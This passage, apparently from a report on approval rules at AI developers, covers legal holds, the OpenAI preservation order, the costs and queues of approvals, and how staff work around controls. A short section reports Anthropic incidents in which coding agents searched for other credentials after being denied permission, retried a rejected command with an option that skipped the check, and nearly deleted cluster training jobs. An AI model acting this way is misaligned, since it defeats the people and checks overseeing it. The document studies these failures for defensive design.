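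Zero Data Retention amounts to switching off conversation logging for one customer. It protects confidential material well, since nobody can steal or demand data the developer hasn't kept, but staff also can't review how the customer used the model. Each such agreement should require a second person's approval, for the same reason that an exemption from a safety classifier should.

A user, or an employee using a customer account, may ask a model for help with an attack and then delete the conversation. Safety staff therefore need a way to place a hold, which stops software from deleting particular records. One investigator should be able to place a hold immediately, but lifting it should require two people because the records can then be deleted.

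Unerasable storage conflicts with a duty to delete users' data. A developer can reduce the conflict by encrypting each user's conversations with a separate key and storing the keys elsewhere. Destroying a user's key makes that user's data unreadable, even in copies that nobody can erase. Software can destroy a user's key automatically for each valid request, but destroying a master key that protects everyone's data should require two people. The developer should settle the legal question of whether a regulator would accept unreadable data as deleted before relying on this method.

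### The preservation order against OpenAI

A court can also forbid a deletion that a privacy policy promises. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and in January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep its conversation logs. The magistrate judge at first declined to make OpenAI keep all of them, and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted.

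On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang's *Order* (2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it. Three days later, she refused OpenAI's request to reconsider, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Court Orders OpenAI to Retain All Output Log Data*. At a hearing on 27 May, she said that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). OpenAI says she also made clear at the hearing that the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise.

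District Judge Sidney Stein left the order to preserve OpenAI user data in place on 26 June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be using the model to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). Most people delete chats for innocent reasons, but with audit logs as with chats, people choose what to delete, so an investigator can't assume that the surviving records are typical.

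The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), entered by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York on 9 October, ended the continuing duty as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to web domains that the publishers had named. Lightcap says that only a small, audited legal and security team can access the stored data. Such limits matter because a hold creates a large collection of private conversations that would otherwise have been deleted.

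The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI obeyed the order. In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs asked the court to penalise OpenAI, alleging that deletion had continued after the order and that the company had to replace more than a million of the 20 million conversations selected as evidence because they were gone. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*). In August, it told the judge that it had not violated a preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The copyright claims were still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in early November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

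An automated cleanup program will keep deleting logs after a court orders them preserved unless someone changes its instructions. Requiring approval for manual deletions would not prevent this. The program has to check for legal holds before it deletes anything, and a lawyer should be able to pause a whole category of deletions without waiting for a second person's approval.

### Why scheduled expiry needs no approval each time

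If users deleted 200,000 chats a day and an approver spent one minute on each, the developer would need more than 400 full-time approvers. They would be looking at conversations that users wanted deleted, and they could rarely refuse a request.

Two people should instead approve the retention policy, which states what kinds of record it covers, how long the developer keeps them and which holds override it. Software then deletes records on schedule under that approval. Changing the policy, deleting records early or lifting a hold requires fresh approval. For conversation logs, one approver should understand the company's privacy duties, since keeping data too long can also break the law.

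The cleanup program should also stop and alert the separate team whenever it is about to delete more than twice the usual amount of audit logs. It normally deletes about one day's worth each night, but after the cut in retention from 365 days to 1, it would try to delete 364 days' worth. The limit would catch that change even if the engineer had found a way around the approval rule.

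## What approvals cost and how wide rules lead to workarounds

So far, each approval in the examples has had a fixed cost, from $50 for a prompt edit to $500 for a weight export. In practice, the cost rises as a developer adds operations to its approval list, because each request waits in a longer queue. Approvers with long queues also read less carefully, so adding harmless operations to the list can weaken the review of dangerous ones.

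### What one request costs

The requester's wait and the approver's reading time are the easiest costs to count. At $200 an hour, ten minutes of waiting and five minutes of reading cost $50. A requester who works on something else while waiting loses less time, but then has to get back into the original task.

Approvers can lose more time to interruptions than to reading. Suppose an approver gets 12 requests a day, reads each in five minutes, and needs another ten minutes each time to get back to his own work. Answering every request as it arrives takes him three hours. Answering them in two batches takes only 80 minutes, but requesters then wait about two hours on average. A developer that wants quick answers has to make approving requests someone's main job for the day.

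Finally, approval rules can stop researchers from trying some experiments at all. A researcher with a hunch that would take 20 minutes to test may drop it if permission takes a day. If 400 researchers each dropped one such experiment a month, the developer would lose 4,800 a year, none of which would appear in a log. A developer can roughly estimate this loss by introducing a rule one team at a time and comparing how many short experiments each team starts.

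Delays affect safety research too. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave safety and alignment jobs priority when it moved paused work to better-protected systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Replacing people with software takes computing power. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring added 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

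### Why waits rise sharply near capacity

Queueing theory gives a simple formula for the mean wait when one approver handles all the requests:

wait = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the number of requests the approver can clear per hour, and arrivals is the number that come in per hour. The wait is the number of hours from filing a request to getting a decision, including the review. An approver who needs five minutes per request has a capacity of 12.

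| Requests per hour | Share of the approver's time in use | Mean wait | One request in 20 waits longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 75% | 20 minutes | 1 hour |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 3 hours |
| 11.5 | 96% | 2 hours | 6 hours |

Going from 6 requests an hour to 11 increases the volume by 83% but makes the mean wait six times as long. If requesters do nothing else while they wait, the total cost rises from $300 to about $2,400 an hour. The cost per request, c in the cost-benefit inequality, therefore rises with the number of requests, so an estimate of c from a small trial will be too low for a much wider rule.

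The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate, and that many reviews are short and a few are long. It also assumes that the approver takes requests in order and does nothing else, and that nobody gives up waiting. The load has to last long enough for the queue to settle, which takes days at 11 requests an hour. The average will not reach 60 minutes if the queue starts empty every morning, but it can if there is a backlog from the day before.

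Real waits can be shorter or longer than this. If every review took exactly five minutes, the mean wait at 11 requests an hour would be about 33 minutes. Waits get longer because researchers tend to file requests in bunches before a deadline and approvers go to meetings. In either case, the wait still rises steeply near capacity.

At 11 requests an hour, adding a second approver to the same queue would cut the mean wait from 60 minutes to just over 6. Each approver would then be free more than half the time, which a manager might mistake for overstaffing.

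### Why honest employees avoid security rules

*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) reports interviews with 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. Their reasons were mainly the burdens and benefits they expected for themselves, and what they thought compliance did for the company. Employees complied up to a certain point, after which compliance fell. The paper therefore compares willingness to comply to a budget, which a company should use where compliance matters most.

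According to the slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, the burden people perceive matters more than the measurable burden, and it accumulates over tasks. A two-minute approval that seems pointless may therefore use up more goodwill than a ten-minute one with an obvious purpose.

Seventeen interviews can suggest why people stop complying, but not how many approvals a day they will accept. The policies discussed also relied largely on employees' cooperation, whereas employees can't simply ignore a rule that software enforces. Their willingness to comply still affects how hard they look for a workaround. Willingness matters even more for approvers, because software can't ensure that they read a request before they click the button.

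In *Learning from “Shadow Security”* (2014), Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse later studied what employees do once they have stopped complying. They analysed interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational in the US and UK. Of these, 108 said they actively protected the information they handled, but 47 described security measures that slowed their main work, and 38 had found their own solutions because IT support or access set-up was slow. Thirteen mentioned using colleagues' accounts. One described a new team member who used other people's logins for about four months, until he got his own access shortly before he was due to leave. Twelve kept copies of working files on their laptops because the company network was unreliable.

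Kirlappos and colleagues call these homemade arrangements shadow security. Line managers often went along with them because they, too, put productivity first. Any developer that plans to use line managers as approvers could face the same problem.

The participants volunteered after reading a company newsletter, so the counts don't show how common each practice was across the workforce. Borrowed logins would also be less useful at an AI developer that requires a physical key for each approval. The finding about local copies applies better to AI developers, because a researcher who waits days for access to a checkpoint has the same reason to keep a private copy and is probably more skilled at automating the copying.

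Hospitals provide more extreme examples. For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (2015), Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers and spoke to 19 security and IT specialists. They found that workarounds were the norm and that staff often taught them to newcomers as correct practice. One physician, whose dictation system timed out after five minutes, estimated that he spent almost 1.5 hours of a 14-hour day logging in. At another hospital, staff put foam cups over the sensors that would have logged them out.

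In one of these cases, a hospital required a doctor's digital thumbprint on every death certificate, but its reader could recognise only one doctor's thumbs, so that doctor signed all the certificates, whoever had treated the patient. Each certificate still had a qualified person's signature, but the signature no longer meant that the signer knew the case. An AI developer would get the same result if one approver answered much faster than the others and everyone sent requests to that person.

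Koppel and colleagues collected vivid cases but did not count how often each occurred. Clinicians also have a better reason than AI researchers to work around controls, since a patient may die while a doctor looks for a password. But the hospital cases show how honest workarounds can help dishonest people hide what they do. In one case, a technician used a physician's PIN to create fake patient reports.

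### Outside approval of software changes

The closest parallel to an approval list is the board that approves software changes at many companies. DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery, found that approval by such a board or by a senior manager slowed delivery, and found no evidence that formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. According to DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, which draws on research from 2019, teams under heavy approval processes release larger batches of changes less often, and larger batches are more likely to cause a failure. Adding approvals after a failure can therefore make another failure more likely.

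In *Implementing technology change*, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reports a similar pattern in finance, based on over a million changes that a sample of firms made to their live systems in 2019. Boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms they rejected none all year. Of the major changes, 3.8% led to an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. Major changes are harder, so this doesn't show that review was useless. The FCA also found that firms with longer-established governance had fewer incidents, which is evidence against abolishing oversight.

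Both sets of findings are about accidents, and neither covers whether approval stops a malicious employee. Engineers can also reverse most software changes, but not the theft of a model. So the findings apply well to prompt edits, classifier settings and model promotions, but weakly to weight exports.

DORA's findings also count against using an approver from outside the requester's team, although an outsider is the safer choice for resuming a training run after a safety stop. DORA recommends that colleagues review each other's changes, and warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its effects. For a prompt edit, a colleague on the same team is usually the better approver because the main danger is a mistake. For resuming a run after a safety stop or exporting weights, independence is worth some loss of speed and knowledge, and such requests should be rare enough for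 an outsider to learn enough about each one.

### The usual workarounds

The easiest workaround is the blanket approval. An approver who has seen the same request 40 times agrees to all requests of that kind for the next three months. Both people save time, and the log still shows two names, but nobody checks the later requests. A blanket approval is dangerous when tired people agree on it informally, but it can be reasonable if it covers a narrow purpose and software enforces its limits, as with a safety case that covers a series of training jobs.

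Exemptions create a similar gap when they outlast their reasons, like a classifier bypass granted for a week that a team still has a year later. Staff can also use a rule's emergency exception for work that isn't an emergency. Across the firms in the FCA's review, emergency changes made up 3% to 5% of the total, but some firms classified almost 20% of their changes as emergencies. Older technology, which was associated with more emergencies, explains part of the difference. Even so, a developer should check whether a sudden rise in urgent requests began the week it introduced a new rule.

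If a rule applies only above a certain size, people split their requests to stay under it, as with training runs kept just below a limit on computing power. If every request means a wait, people put as much as possible into each one, as in DORA's finding about large batches. A request with 40 unrelated changes may have a misleading title, and an approver who reads the first five changes carefully may accept the other 35 on trust.

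Researchers can also move work to a system that the rule doesn't cover, such as an older cluster, a laptop or an outside service. This workaround does the most damage because the approval records don't show it. Requests fall, waits get shorter, and the rule seems to be working better. The security team has to look outside those records, for example by checking whether activity on uncovered systems rose when the rule took effect.

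### More requests from AI agents

AI agents increase the number of requests much faster than an AI company can train people to approve them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to double their output with AI. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before they take effect.

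| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The load per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer commented on about as many pull requests as before, roughly three a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. Late in the period, the company began letting an AI reviewer approve some changes automatically.

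The queue formula shows why something had to change. Suppose a group of approvers gets 6 requests an hour and can clear 12. If requests grow by a factor of 3.1 and the group by a factor of 1.5, it gets 18.6 requests an hour but can clear only 18. The backlog then grows by about five requests every working day, so the average wait is no longer stable.

Engineers did not undo changes at a higher rate, and the share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. This suggests that much of the lost human review had not been preventing obvious failures. But He and colleagues warn that such measures miss many defects, and a hidden backdoor would not show up in them. The data also come from one company with generous AI budgets and many new projects, so the growth may be unusually fast.

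Other research also finds that AI-written code changes how people review, but the findings differ on whether it leads to more review or less. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in the open-source projects it examined, most pull requests made by people and AI together closed without explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. Research by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, although changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion.

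Agents can also get around controls on their own. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases from Anthropic's log of incidents with its own coding agents. In one, an agent that lacked permission searched for other credentials. In another, an agent retried a rejected command with an option that skipped the check. If an agent is refused an operation on the approval list, it should therefore stop trying until a person decides what happens next.

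### How approvers stop paying attention

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Although this is not multi-party approval, it shows how people respond to frequent requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. An earlier company figure was 93%.

A high approval rate could mean that nearly all the commands are safe, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. It paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and told them it was evaluating them, but not on what. During each session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

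The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automatic check. A security engineer reviewing a weight export would surely catch more than 17% of bad requests. The decline in the catch rate over a session is more likely to carry over to such reviews than the rate itself. In the earlier invented case, if approvers lost attention in the same proportion while the export rule stayed the same, the share of thefts that approval alone stops would fall from 50% to about 15%, and the yearly loss prevented would fall from $5 million to about $1.5 million.

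People also look for ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules that allowed nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them but only 3% of its individual requests. They probably rejected many of those plans because they preferred another approach, not because they saw a danger. Still, the rejections suggest that people read a request when it describes a whole piece of work and gives them a real decision to make. A developer should ask an approver to judge one complete export or one series of tests, not each command it involves.

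Software has to handle the rest. Anthropic says permission prompts can require a developer to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. If 400 researchers each generated 100 requests a day, their colleagues could not review all 40,000. Anthropic's automatic check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, it would wrongly block 160 of the 40,000 requests. The check caught 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment.

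In a different test, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and Anthropic says the check should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. But it did stop an agent at Anthropic that was about to end processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster and delete training jobs running on hundreds of chips. A sensible arrangement is to run every agent action through an automatic check and also send operations on the approval list to a person, even if the check finds nothing wrong.

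### The case for a wide list

One argument for wide rules is that developers don't know all the dangerous routes in advance, so they should require approval for any operation that might be one. Otherwise, a thief will choose an operation that nobody reviews. If twelve operations could each be used to move the weights out of the protected environment and only ten need approval, an insider who has read the list will use one of the other two.

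Supporters of a wide list can also argue that habits form early. A new employee who needs a colleague's agreement from the first day will probably see it as part of the job. If the company adds the same rule two years later, she loses a freedom she is used to and may take the change as distrust. The hospitals that taught newcomers workarounds show how long bad habits can last, and it seems reasonable to expect good habits to last as long.

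The argument about thieves is sound, but least privilege and egress limits can close many of these routes without an approver. Requiring a person's approval is worthwhile only for the routes that have to stay open. The argument about habits also counts against wide rules, because an employee who gets 50 harmless requests a day from her first week will learn to approve them without reading.

### The case for a narrow list

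Supporters of a narrow list can cite the fall in attention during the Claude Code experiment and the steep rise in waiting times near capacity. Workarounds also make thieves harder to find because, as Kirlappos and colleagues note, widespread non-compliance obscures the signs of an attack. A security team can investigate every use of an unofficial copying route if staff use it five times a year, but if slow approvals lead them to use it 5,000 times, a theft through that route looks like ordinary work.

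A narrow list can also fail, because the developer may guess wrong about what is dangerous. The gap in OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face incident shows how this can happen. Lists can also become too narrow because teams delayed by approvals ask for exceptions. Those teams can show how many hours an exception would save, but nobody can show which thefts the rule prevented.

These studies don't settle the dispute, because none of them measured attempts to steal or sabotage an AI model. On balance, the evidence favours having people approve a short list of operations, with logs and automatic checks covering far more. But supporters of a wide list are right that developers should require approval from the start for any new operation that could do serious harm. This takes little effort while requests are still rare, and dropping a rule later is much easier than persuading people to accept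 a new one. Developers should drop the requirement only if experience shows that another control is enough.

### Speed and security at OpenAI

Commercial pressure may determine how many operations the list covers before anyone weighs these arguments. The Indian Express reported, citing five people familiar with the matter, that some OpenAI employees raised security concerns even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. They took the concerns to senior leaders and the board. Some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with competitors such as Google and Anthropic than about security.

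Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was a researcher at OpenAI in 2023, warned that year in an internal memo that China could infiltrate the company. He gave the memo the title "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". According to three people familiar with the matter, he shared it with some board members after an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker reached only messaging channels open to the whole company.

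Three people also said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes (isolated environments) in which researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their work, and the company did not always test the changes for security problems. Researchers who adapt a tool to get their work done are doing much the same as the employees in the shadow security interviews, but the tool they change may be the barrier between a capable model and the internet.

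OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. She said its recent actions showed the programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". The company says it now regularly reviews its internal tools. Two people familiar with the matter said it has also put a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, in charge of securing its internal systems. One of them said Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

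Most of the critics are anonymous, and those who left may have done so partly because they disagreed with the company. DePue's comment is about AI leaders' incentives in general. None of the accounts describes OpenAI rejecting or weakening an approval rule for the sake of speed. But the accounts do suggest that a rule has to survive when managers want results quickly, and a manager will find it easier to defend 200 approvals a year than 200,000. The same pressure could also lead a company to leave out an operation that belongs on the list.

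Security measures can also make recruiting harder. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a more open research culture to attract employees and encourage the creativity behind new discoveries. Requiring approval to read colleagues' research notes would change that culture a great deal, unlike requiring approval to export weights, which hardly affects it.

### Signs that a list is too wide

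A developer can detect an overloaded rule from records that its approval system already keeps, though every one of the numbers can mislead.

| Measure | Warning sign | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | The slowest 5% of requests take more than half a working day | It leaves out work that people never requested |
| Refusal rate | Almost no refusals or questions among thousands of requests | Staff may file only sound requests |
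| Exemptions | Their number grows, or many outlast their original reason | Staff may have moved to systems where they need no exemption |
| Requests per approver | Approvers get more than they can read in the time they have | An average can hide one person who approves most of them |

Developers should look at the slowest requests as well as the average. At 11 requests an hour in the earlier example, the mean wait is one hour, but one request in 20 takes more than three. People probably remember those slow requests when they decide whether to ask next time. DORA suggests measuring separately how long low-, medium- and high-risk changes wait. It also recommends asking team members how confident they are of getting approval in a reasonable time. Their confidence may fall before they start avoiding the process.

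The refusal rate needs careful interpretation when the list of operations requiring approval is short, because there are few requests to judge from. If a developer handles 200 export requests a year, 1% of them are bad, and approvers catch half of the bad ones, it should expect one refusal a year and will see none in about 37% of years. With 20,000 requests and the same rates, it should expect 100 refusals, so a year without any would mean that approvers weren't reading the requests. The developer should also count requests that approvers send back with a question, because a good question often leads the requester to correct or withdraw the request.

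A more direct test is to plant bad requests, as Anthropic did with its testers. The security team could file 20 false requests over a year, each with an error that a careful reader would notice, and set the system to block the operation even if an approver agrees. Twenty is too few for a precise estimate. If approvers caught 15, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 95%. But if they caught only three, the developer would know it had a serious problem. Staff should know that these tests happen, and the security team should use the results to judge the rule, not to punish individuals.

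A rule can draw few complaints even when it isn't working, because employees who expect no answer stop reporting problems. In the shadow security interviews, eight people said that the concerns they had reported seemed to go unnoticed. A company can find workarounds that the approval system can't record by asking a few requesters each month what they did the last time approval took too long.

The remedy depends on which measure is bad. If waits are long but approvers catch most of the planted requests, the developer needs more approvers. If approvers miss most of the planted requests because they have too many requests to review, the developer should find the operations that produce the most requests and the fewest refusals, and consider moving those to an automatic check. If exemptions are multiplying for a single operation, its rule probably covers legitimate daily work and needs to be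 narrower.
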